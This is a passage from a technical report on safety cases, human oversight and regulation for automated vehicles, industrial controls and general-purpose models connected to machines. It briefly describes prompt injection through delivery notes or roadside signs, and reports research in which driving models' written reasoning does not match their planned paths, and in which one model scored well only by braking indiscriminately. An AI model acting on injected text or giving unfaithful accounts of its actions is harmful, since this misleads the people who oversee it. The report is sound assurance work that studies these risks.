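This avoids the vigilance problem and suits decisions that can wait. After the collision with a girl in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. If a remote assistant had checked the scene before the Cruise taxi moved, the dragging might have been prevented. But Waymo also told Markey that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an assistant confirms it, so a car may move without this check.

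On 12 January in Austin, a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a stopped car past a school bus, which shows that an assistant can create a hazard as well as remove one. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) raises the question of whether a slow connection contributed. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres, while a person needs seconds to look and answer, so the wrong judgement seems a more important problem than the delay. A safer rule might let an assistant keep the car waiting but not release it while the car's cameras still appear to show a stop signal. Cars would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses.

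Delay matters more when someone drives the car remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that Markey's office cites as potentially dangerous for remote driving.

People are sometimes still needed after a self-driving vehicle stops. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes incidents in which police or fire crews had to contact a remote assistant or disable the self-driving system themselves, which took time from more urgent work.

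All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often assistants intervene. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real question is whether the car and the assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo's crash record measures that combination, since assistants were available during the miles it covers. But without intervention rates, outsiders cannot tell how much the record depends on the assistants, or whether it would hold if Waymo had twice as many cars for each assistant.

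Long shifts could also lead remote assistants to make more mistakes. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, and Bridges and colleagues multiply their estimate of human error by five for a working day that long. They developed that figure for industrial plants, so it may not hold for remote assistance, but it is a reason to measure the effect there.

### How much credit a safety analysis may give

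In the process industry, engineers can count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection. They usually assign it a risk reduction factor of 10, which assumes the operator fails one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows a higher claim only if the whole arrangement, including the operator, meets the IEC 61511 standard. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether plants do enough to ensure even the usual 90% success rate.

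Bridges and colleagues and the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written after Buncefield, set similar conditions for the credit:

- The alarm must not depend on the part whose failure caused the problem, and the operator needs a working valve or pump to stop the flow.
- An operator whose own mistake started the sequence gets no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue or confusion behind the mistake may persist.
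- The operator must have written instructions and training for that alarm.
- The plant must check regularly that operators respond correctly and in time.
- There must be enough time to notice the alarm, decide what to do and finish doing it.

Laws that require human oversight, discussed below, would not by themselves bring about any of these conditions.

The tank's safeguards together need a risk reduction of 500. Crediting an operator with a reduction of 10 would leave the automatic shutoff needing only 50. The shutoff could then fail on 2% of demands, which is in the SIL 1 range instead of SIL 2.

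Bridges and colleagues want operators to have more than five minutes to respond from a control room, and this response time to be no more than half the time before the accident. The alarm therefore has to sound at least ten minutes before an overflow. At the original filling rate of 5 millimetres a second, the level rises 3 metres in ten minutes, so the alarm would have to sound when the 4-metre tank was only a quarter full. Operators would hear it during every normal filling and soon learn to ignore it. With a pump a tenth as powerful, the alarm could sound at 3.7 metres, and the credit would be reasonable if the tank normally stayed below that level.

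A driver with five seconds to take over would earn no credit under these rules. Carmakers instead account for the driver through the controllability score in ISO 26262. To justify a favourable score, a manufacturer needs to know how the slowest drivers perform, not just the average takeover time.

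## How a safety case is built, approved and kept current

By the end of development, engineers have a list of hazards, a risk budget, test results, and perhaps a monitor with a calculated margin and some risk reduction credited to a human operator. Someone then has to decide whether the system is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the reasoning so that an outsider can check it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

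*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the vehicle stops within 12 metres". Evidence is a test result, proof or record that supports a claim. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence is enough, or why several small claims together establish a larger one. The case starts with one claim about the whole system in a stated use. The argument usually divides this claim by hazard, and keeps dividing until each claim is small enough for evidence to support directly.

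A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists the evidence a low-speed automated vehicle would need, on its design and operation, safety analysis, testing and safety management. The case must also explain why these items are sufficient when taken together, according to the report. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that carmakers are already familiar with safety cases because ISO 26262 requires one.

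### One branch for a driverless shuttle's brakes

Suppose a city wants to run driverless shuttles in daylight on a mapped route, at up to 30 km/h. One hazard is that a shuttle brakes for no reason and throws standing passengers to the floor. Another, which this branch of the safety case covers, is that a shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path.

The shuttle travels 4.2 metres in the half-second between a camera image and full braking, then another 6.9 metres while braking at 5 m/s², so it needs about 11 metres to stop. To leave a margin, the engineers require the network to detect a person by the time the shuttle is 15 metres away.

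The city tolerates one collision of this kind per million hours of service, and expects each shuttle to need to brake for someone about once in 1,000 hours. The automatic braking may therefore fail in one of every 1,000 such encounters, a probability of 0.001. The engineers allocate 0.0006 of that to detection and the other 0.0004 to everything after it.

| Part of the case | What it states | Assumption or doubt |
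|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The shuttle is acceptably safe on its route, in daylight, at up to 30 km/h | The operator may be tempted to run it at dusk |
| Argument by hazard | Each hazard has its own claim, and together they cover the risk | The analysis may have missed a hazard |
| Claim about this hazard | The shuttle fails to stop for at most 1 in 1,000 people in its path | People enter the path at least 15 metres ahead |
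| Claim about detection | The network reports the person too late in at most 0.06% of encounters | The person is visible to the camera |
| Evidence for detection | 5,000 independent test encounters without a late report | The test encounters resemble those on the route |
| Claim about braking | The shuttle then fails to stop within 12 metres in at most 0.04% of encounters | The tyres and road surface are as good as in the tests |
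| Evidence for braking | Failure rates of the parts; measured stops on wet and dry roads | The route may be icy in winter |

The engineers need to answer each entry in the last column. They can deal with ice by adding a temperature limit to the design domain. They can't rule out a missed hazard, so they should record in the safety case what they did to look for one and what would reveal it in service.

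This branch depends on engineers being able to test detection separately from braking. In an end-to-end system, a single AI model performs the whole driving task and may not produce a list of detected people that engineers can check. They would then have to support the claim about the hazard by testing the complete vehicle. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN's working group on automated driving to consider special requirements for such systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues the group's papers. Japan's concerns included the difficulty of reproducing a failure and finding its cause.

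### A published example with stop signs

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers how to build this kind of argument for a learned component. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies it to a network that detects stop signs. The steps are similar to those in the AMLAS guidance, for which Hawkins was also the lead author.

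The example begins with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing that by the number of signs the car will meet gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The camera records each sign many times as the car approaches, so the designers also have to decide how many detections the driving software needs before it acts. The network must therefore detect a stop sign in 95% of images taken within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and stay within a limit on false detections. Hawkins doesn't publish the permissible number of misses or the calculation, so readers can't check whether 95% is strict enough, just as they couldn't with SMIRK's 93%.

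Hawkins then replaces these requirements with a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, so a network with very few false detections could pass despite missing too many signs. Hawkins requires a justification that meeting the threshold satisfies all the original requirements. Testing each requirement separately would be simpler and easier to defend.

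The car is meant for British roads, but the roughly 52,000 images in the data set come from Germany and show 43 classes of sign. The developers removed signs that Britain doesn't use, argued that their camera was comparable to the car's, and added artificial rain, fog and glare. One of their requirements is that the data contain equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations. A data set with at most 43 classes cannot meet this requirement, because the regulations contain hundreds of signs. The gap probably matters little for stop signs, but an assessor should expect to find it acknowledged in the safety case.

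People who had not developed the network prepared the verification data and concentrated on difficult conditions. In artificial haze, the chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The requirement covers fog from "none" to "high", so the safety case still has to show what density of real fog corresponds to that level. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report limits like this to the engineers responsible for the rest of the car, who could make it slow down or not drive in thicker fog.

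### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulations for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum adopted two regulations with closely related content because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and other countries recognise that approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

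Both rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on four other requirements, which the law firm Sidley describes in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026):

- The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the responsibilities and procedures by which it controls risk from development to the end of service. Internal and external auditors check it periodically.
- Tests must be credible. Manufacturers combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and have to show how far each simulator can be trusted.
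- A safety case must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.
- After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate and report safety problems, and use what it learns to update its list of hazards.

Vehicles must also carry a recorder for safety-related driving data.

The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules set no numerical limit, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. Two credible estimates of the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco, discussed above, differ by a factor of five, and neither is limited to competent and careful drivers.

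Under Regulation No. 185, the approval authority or a technical service working for it examines the safety case and runs its own tests. Draft guidance catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs lets assessors choose test situations based on the claims in the safety case, including some at or beyond the edge of the design domain. If the vehicle crashes during testing, the manufacturer has to find the cause and, if the driving system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem before approval. The guidance is less strict about sample sizes. One proposal from April 2026 removed a reference to statistical methods for deciding how many fallback tests are enough and encouraged manufacturers to justify the number themselves.

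Regulation No. 185 has not yet taken effect. UN News expected this to take about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*), but the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The GTR does not bind anyone directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each participating country should start the process of bringing some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley considers the United States almost certain not to copy the text into its own regulations. NHTSA is instead preparing voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

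### Standards for cars, aircraft and railways

The UN rules are further along than most of the alternatives.

| Instrument | Field | Who checks | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR No. 26 | Automated driving | Depends on national law | Adopted June 2026; awaits national laws |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving | Approval authority | Due to take effect January 2027 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Manufacturer or its assessor | Available since 2024 |
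| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other products | Independent assessor | Available since 2020 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Aviation | EASA and national authorities | Proposal |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | Authorities that choose to accept it | Draft in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All industries | Manufacturer or its assessor | Examples in committee draft, April 2026 |
| Amendment to EN 50716 | Railway software | Railway safety assessor | Draft; publication expected April 2027 |

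UL 4600, an American standard whose development Koopman led, requires a safety case for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the case must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires independent assessment, though the assessor can work for the same company. The standard doesn't set a minimum level of performance, and it has no legal force unless a regulator or customer demands it.

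The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published NPA 2025-07 in November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. According to an EASA overview (2026), applicants would have to state the system's intended function and limits, show that the data represent the conditions of use, test the model outside ordinary conditions, give the human a workable role and plan how to detect problems in service. EASA says AI cannot lower the level of safety expected in aviation.

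In June 2026 EASA (2026) also released the proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, which is non-binding guidance. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA sorts AI into levels 0 to 3 by the human's role, from AI that gathers information to AI that acts with little or no human intervention. These levels do not measure authority in the sense used here, because a learned controller with no human supervisor would be at level 3 even if a conventional monitor could overrule its every command.

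SAE and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, have been jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, and EASA's September 2026 overview doesn't mention it. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is planned to succeed the technical report that supplied the usage levels A1 to D. According to BSI, specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. It will cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions.

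Railway engineers will get less help from the draft amendment to EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, which adds guidance on AI tools but no new technical requirements. National committees could comment on the draft until June 2026, and iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces part of it. The draft lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving: making the training data complete enough, verifying the trained software, confirming that it has learned the right function, and protecting it against small changes to its inputs that cause errors. It describes these problems well but gives manufacturers that want to use a neural network in signalling no method for solving them.

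### Would fixed tests be better?

The alternative to a safety case is a prescriptive test. Under NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking, for example, cars approach pedestrian dummies at set speeds in daylight and darkness, and a car fails if it touches one. Sidley notes that US law requires federal vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Such tests are easy to repeat, treat every manufacturer alike and require little judgement from the regulator.

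Passing a standard test is limited evidence that a car is safe. If a standard required 20 runs and a car passed all of them, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 14% of such runs. Developers also know the test in advance and can train the network on similar scenes. A general test is also unlikely to include a hazard specific to one design, such as the conflict between Waymo's new prediction method and its rule about clearing the way for buses.

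A safety case can cover such hazards if its authors find them. But it takes longer to prepare and assess, and two authorities may reach different conclusions about the same case. The UN working party set up workshops in September 2026 partly so that countries can compare their interpretations.

Regulators can require both safety cases and fixed tests. The European Union already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to supply safety documentation as well as meet performance requirements and pass tests. China plans a national regulation based on the GTR with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Combining the two seems the most sensible approach, because fixed tests set a minimum that manufacturers must meet whatever their safety case argues, and the safety case covers what the tests leave out.

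### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, made the best-known criticism of safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in certification. She argued that people trying to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She thought engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was no real evidence that safety cases work better than other kinds of regulation.

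The standard example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared the safety case, which should have exposed this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that work on the Nimrod safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, without making this clear to its customer. The review proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter and easier to understand, and having the people who operate the aircraft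 do more of the work.

Independent review helps only if assessors have enough time, full access to the data and the power to refuse approval. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which approved the work without reading it properly.

A safety case can also record the counter-evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, writers list "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. For SMIRK, one defeater might be that the check for unfamiliar images rejects people who look different from those in the training data. The 2,546 missed detections of the construction worker would have made this defeater very hard to dismiss.

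Authors can also state how confident they are in each step. For the shuttle, suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the hazard list is good enough, 95% confident in the detection claim if the tests are realistic, 90% confident that they are, and 99% confident in the brakes. The doubts are 5%, 5%, 10% and 1%, which add up to 21%. Confidence in the whole branch could therefore be as low as 79%, even though confidence in each step is at least 90%. The largest doubt is about whether the tests are realistic, so making them more realistic would help most.

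These percentages are judgements, and adding them together doesn't make them more accurate. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence and showed that they can produce implausible results. Such numbers are useful for comparing the weak points of a case, but a regulator should not treat 79% as a measured probability that the shuttle is safe.

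### Checking the case against operation

A safety case contains predictions that evidence from operation can disprove. A safety performance indicator is a measurement that engineers attach to a claim in the safety case, with a limit beyond which they stop relying on the claim. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as crashes and injuries, while leading indicators count warning signs such as near misses.

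The shuttle shows why leading indicators are necessary. If 100 shuttles each run ten hours a day, the fleet has to brake for someone about once a day, and would need almost 14 years to collect 5,000 such encounters. But the engineers can also replay lidar recordings to check how early the network reported everyone else the shuttles passed. If each shuttle passes 100 people an hour, this gives 100,000 observations a day. At the rate in the safety case, the network would report at most about 60 of them too late. If there were 90 late reports in one day, the probability of getting that many or more by chance would be less than 1 in 1,000, provided the observations are independent.

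The cause might be drift, a gradual change in the inputs while the network stays the same. For example, people wear darker coats and the sun is lower in winter, and the lens gets scratched over time. People on the pavement behave differently from those who step into the road, so a good result would not prove the detection claim, though a bad one would be a strong reason to investigate.

Finding a good indicator is harder for a car in mixed traffic. In a paper for the UN group, the European Commission tested measures on SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of everyday US driving that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead correctly identified the crash 88% of the time, and time to collision 83%. These results come from human drivers, and separating crashes from ordinary driving is easier than predicting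 the next crash of an automated fleet. The two measures also would not have revealed that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses.

Regulators depend on reports from manufacturers. *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal from the British transport research company TRL, would require an immediate report of any event that invalidates the safety case, and periodic reports of other data so that the regulator can look for trends. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* warns against directly comparing an early fleet's incident rate with that of human drivers, because the fleet will have driven far fewer miles and may face different risks.

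The UN rules also require reports of serious events and performance problems, but countries and manufacturers are still discussing which ones count. For example, a vehicle must report that it failed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for something close to a safe state. SAE pointed out in April 2026 that, as written, the rule does not require a report if the vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). On that reading, a car that stopped in a live motorway lane might go unreported unless something else triggered a report. California's 2026 rules partly address this by requiring companies running driverless vehicles to file quarterly reports on vehicles that became immobilised (California DMV, 2026).

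Because every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software, a fault can appear in all of them at once. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for such failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

### Which changes undo which evidence

Retraining restarts the count of failure-free tests. Other changes affect less of the safety case, and some affect it even when nobody modifies the vehicle. Engineers can trace which claims a change affects if they have linked each piece of evidence to the claim it supports.

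| Change to the shuttle service | Evidence in doubt | Evidence that mostly survives |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | Detection tests; the network's record in service | Braking tests |
| Fitting a different camera | Detection tests; suitability of the training data | Braking tests |
| Fitting different brake pads | Braking tests; failure rates of the parts | Detection tests |
| Running at dusk | Detection tests; the expected number of encounters | Braking tests |
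| Raising the top speed to 40 km/h | Braking tests; the 15-metre requirement | Detection rate at 15 metres |
| Electric scooters become common | Assumptions about how people enter the path | Braking tests |

A change can make good evidence irrelevant. At the higher speed of 40 km/h, the shuttle needs about 18 metres to stop, so it could hit someone whom the network reported at 15 metres, as required. The safety case would no longer hold, even though the network would be as accurate as before.

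After retraining, engineers can save time and find new mistakes by replaying the same 5,000 recorded encounters through the new network. But the recordings become weaker evidence each time the engineers use them to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure, but the engineers should still test the final version on some encounters they have never used.

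Engineers also need to know when a component has changed. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update an AI model without the system owner's control, so the version in use may no longer be the one the safety case covers. The railway draft describes a similar problem with cloud-based development tools and recommends recording the versions of their models and data, or keeping local copies. For a component with any control over a physical process, a sensible rule is to check which claims in the safety case an update affects before installing it.

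In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, a manufacturer must assess whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must get an extension or a new approval before releasing the update. This rule is difficult to apply to a learned component, because a little retraining can change its behaviour in situations the retraining was not meant to affect. In May 2026 the UN group still listed thresholds for system updates as future work.

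The shuttle's operator should seek approval again before running it at dusk or at 40 km/h, because either change alters the top claim. New brake pads of the same specification might need only a record and a few test stops. Retraining is the hardest case because the claims stay the same but most of the evidence for detection no longer applies. If every retraining required a full new approval, manufacturers might put off fixing known faults. The authority could reduce the delay by approving the test procedure in advance, including fresh encounters and a limited first release, and reviewing only versions that fail it or change the claims.

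In the United States, manufacturers usually have no federal approval to renew when they change their software. They can release new software on their own judgement, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it is unsafe. Waymo released software with a school-bus fault under this system.

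## What changes when a general-purpose model is connected to machines

Most of the components discussed so far do one job, such as finding pedestrians or moving a valve. Developers train a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, for many tasks, usually without knowing what machine a customer will connect it to. How the customer connects the model determines how much authority it has over the machine.

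### Four ways to connect a model

The simplest use is advice. Suppose the level in the solvent tank keeps rising although the inflow valve is shut. The operator types a question, and software sends it to a language model along with recent readings and the plant manual. The model's reply gives backflow through the drain line as the probable cause. The operator checks this against the readings and closes the drain valve from the control panel. The model has no connection to any valve, but if its reply had given a faulty gauge as the cause, the operator might have ignored a real overfill.

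A model can also write controller code. An engineer asks for a program that shuts the inflow valve at 3.8 metres, reads the code, runs it on a simulated tank and loads it onto the controller. The controller then runs the fixed program without the model. Engineers can review and test that program like any other, so this is probably the easiest connection to assure. A limit in the wrong unit could still get past a reviewer and stay in the controller for years. The advantage disappears if the model can rewrite the program while the plant is running.

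Developers can instead restrict the model to a fixed list of approved skills, such as "pick up a drum" or "drive to a bay". When a worker says "clear the aisle", the model chooses a drum and a destination, conventional software checks the drum's weight and the route, and each skill runs within its own speed limits. The model cannot invent a movement, but it can still have the drum put down in front of an emergency exit. Testing each command separately would not reveal this hazard, and testing every sequence would be impractical, because five skills at 20 locations make 100 commands and therefore 10 billion sequences of five commands.

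A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements directly. In NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1, a language component receives camera images and a prompt and writes out its reasoning, and an action component then produces the car's path (*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, 2026). Nothing else limits that path unless the designers add a monitor.

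| Connection | Model's output | What stands between the output and the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Advising an operator | Text | The operator's judgement and the ordinary controls |
| Writing controller code | A program | Review and testing before installation |
| Choosing approved skills | The name of a skill and a target | Software checks and the limits built into each skill |
| Vision-language-action model | A path or a series of movements | Only the limits and monitors that designers add |

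The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) names early research examples. Code as Policies wrote robot programs, SayCan used a language model to plan a robot's tasks, and RT-2 generated robot movements the same way a language model generates words.

### What becomes harder to assure

Engineers could test the tank's original network across its whole range of levels and flows, but they cannot list everything an operator might ask of a language model or a household might ask of a robot. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table, which few engineers would think to write a requirement against.

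Language models also generate answers partly at random, so one safe answer is weak evidence that the next answer to the same question will be safe. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need 3,000 safe answers in a row to one question to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to it are dangerous. They can often turn the randomness off, but rewording the question slightly may still produce a different answer.

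Large models can be slow to respond. The stronger pump raises the tank's level 2 centimetres a second, so if a model controlling the tank took 10 seconds to respond, the safety margin would have to grow by 20 centimetres. A car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres during each second of delay. In Alpamayo 1, writing out the reasoning was the main source of delay, so explaining each action before taking it lengthens the reaction time.

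Language models also receive instructions and data in the same form. A sentence in a delivery note, or on a sign in front of a camera, may influence the model as if the operator had written it. CISA lists this weakness, called prompt injection, among the risks of AI in industrial plants. A conventional controller that reads a tank level as a number is not vulnerable to it. Testing cannot rule out every such influence, so a cautious designer assumes that an outsider might choose any command available to the model, and removes or blocks those that would then be dangerous.

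Finally, the supplier may replace the model. Test results from driving and robotics, discussed below, show how much a new version can change.

### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

The main safety argument for general-purpose models is that their broad training should help them interpret unusual scenes. For example, a narrow detector may never have learned what a fallen ladder looks like, but a model trained on much of the internet probably has.

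Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues tested whether this helps a car react in *ReactBench-AD* (November 2026). They took 4,273 real driving scenes and digitally added a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car at a point the vehicle would reach in 0.5 to 2 seconds. They compared each model's planned path with and without the object. The six models, all with publicly available weights, were four VLAs and two related models based on video generators (DriveWAM and SimWAM). The table shows how much the share of safe plans rose when the model could see an object two seconds ahead. Each model was tested on the kind of scenes it had trained on.

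| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 points | 35.7 points | 25.7 points |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Even in the best case, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Both Alpamayo models usually recognized pedestrians. In the great majority of pedestrian scenes, they generated text saying that the car should slow down or stop for the person, but then most often produced a path with too little braking.

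Training for a better score on ordinary driving seems to have made this worse. ReCogDrive's developers released a version from each of three training stages. Across the three versions, its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its improvement for stationary cars at low speed fell from 10.4 points to 3.3.

The weakness was fairly easy to reduce. Theodoridis and colleagues briefly retrained the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path, using edited scenes with emergency braking. Averaged over all objects and distances, its improvement rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. It also braked for animals, which were not in the new training data. In unedited images of a stopped vehicle ahead, its share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%, though almost half were still unsafe. Its score on ordinary driving hardly changed. These results support the argument that broad training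 helps with unfamiliar objects, provided that developers also teach the emergency response.

These are single four-second plans, and a real car would replan several times in that period, so some late reactions might still prevent a collision. A closed-loop test can capture this because the simulated car follows the plan and the model then receives the new view. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) used such tests to count how often the car left the road or came too close to other traffic.

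Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, went further and used a full-size vehicle. They retrained ReCogDrive on simulated pedestrians stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and after each round they generated more of the cases it failed. The model's collision-free score in simulation rose from 39.0% to 76.5%. On the real vehicle, it passed safely in 4 of 5 runs, compared with 1 of 5 before retraining. Ten runs are too few to establish that retraining helped on the real vehicle. If it had made no difference, chance alone would split the five safe runs at least this favourably about 10% of the time.

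The model had mainly learned to slow down before it reached the parked vehicle, and its braking after the pedestrian appeared was still limited. Luo and colleagues also trained it on matching scenes with no pedestrian. Without these scenes in training, the collision-free score rose to 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. That version would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only collisions.

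### Do stated reasons count as evidence?

A model that explains its actions may give an assessor information that an ordinary network can't, but only if the explanation affects the car's path. Otherwise, an assessor who reads "slowing for the pedestrian" can't conclude that the car slowed for that reason.

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested whether driving models' written reasoning affects their planned paths by editing the reasoning while keeping the camera images the same (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*). Editing the reasoning to contradict Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved its path an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did, about a fifth of the change from blanking the cameras. On the same scenes, replacing AutoVLA's reasoning with text from a different scene moved its path by only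 0.11 metres, while deleting the text moved it by 0.67 metres. AutoVLA's path therefore depended more on the presence of reasoning text than on its content.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car went in the direction the model had stated. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes, no better than a coin toss. This figure may be too low, because they judged direction by which side the path ended on. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend would count as a contradiction.

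AutoVLA's path matched the direction stated in its text in 66 of 74 scenes, although the path depended little on the text's content. The two can agree because the model produces both from the same images. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) likewise argues that agreement between reasoning and action is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

A safety case should therefore not use the model's stated reason as evidence of why the car acted. The text could still be useful as a sensor. If the model writes that a pedestrian is ahead, a conventional rule could apply the brakes whatever path the model plans. In the ReactBench-AD scenes, this rule would have triggered for most of the added pedestrians. Engineers would have to measure the text's missed detections and false alarms, as with any other detector, and allow for the time the model takes to write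 it.

### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Passengers can give instructions to some vision-language-action (VLA) driving models, which creates a hazard that earlier automated cars did not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses this hazard with two reusable arguments, developed using the 2025 driving model SimLingo.

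The researchers began with a conventional automotive hazard analysis. They listed nine driving situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and worked out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. Because this kind of analysis covers only what goes wrong, they then added "safe events", the expected results of following a safe instruction.

The first pattern is an argument that the system rejects dangerous instructions, and the second is an argument that it accepts suitable ones. Each divides its claim by driving situation until evidence can support the smaller claims directly. For example, one smaller claim might be that the car refuses to reverse when someone is behind it. For SimLingo, one reason for the second pattern is to avoid penalty points in the simulator. The reason is stronger in a real car, where ignoring a passenger who shouts "stop" could injure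 someone.

The patterns show where the evidence should go but do not set a tolerable failure rate. SimLingo's safety case applies only to the CARLA simulator, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. They also recognise that an instruction's safety depends on context. "Turn left" can become dangerous within a second, so a list of safe and dangerous instructions for each situation would be hard to complete. Given the results for Alpamayo, the evidence should also come from the car's movements, because a written refusal would be no use if the car reversed anyway.

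### What robot safety scores measure

Robot developers usually report how often a model completes a task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether robots broke safety rules during the task. It ran 24 models on two existing sets of simulated tasks and applied up to eight rules to each run. A robot broke a rule if, for example, it pressed on something with more than 200 newtons, moved an unrelated object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilted a held object by more than 15 degrees when the task didn't require it.

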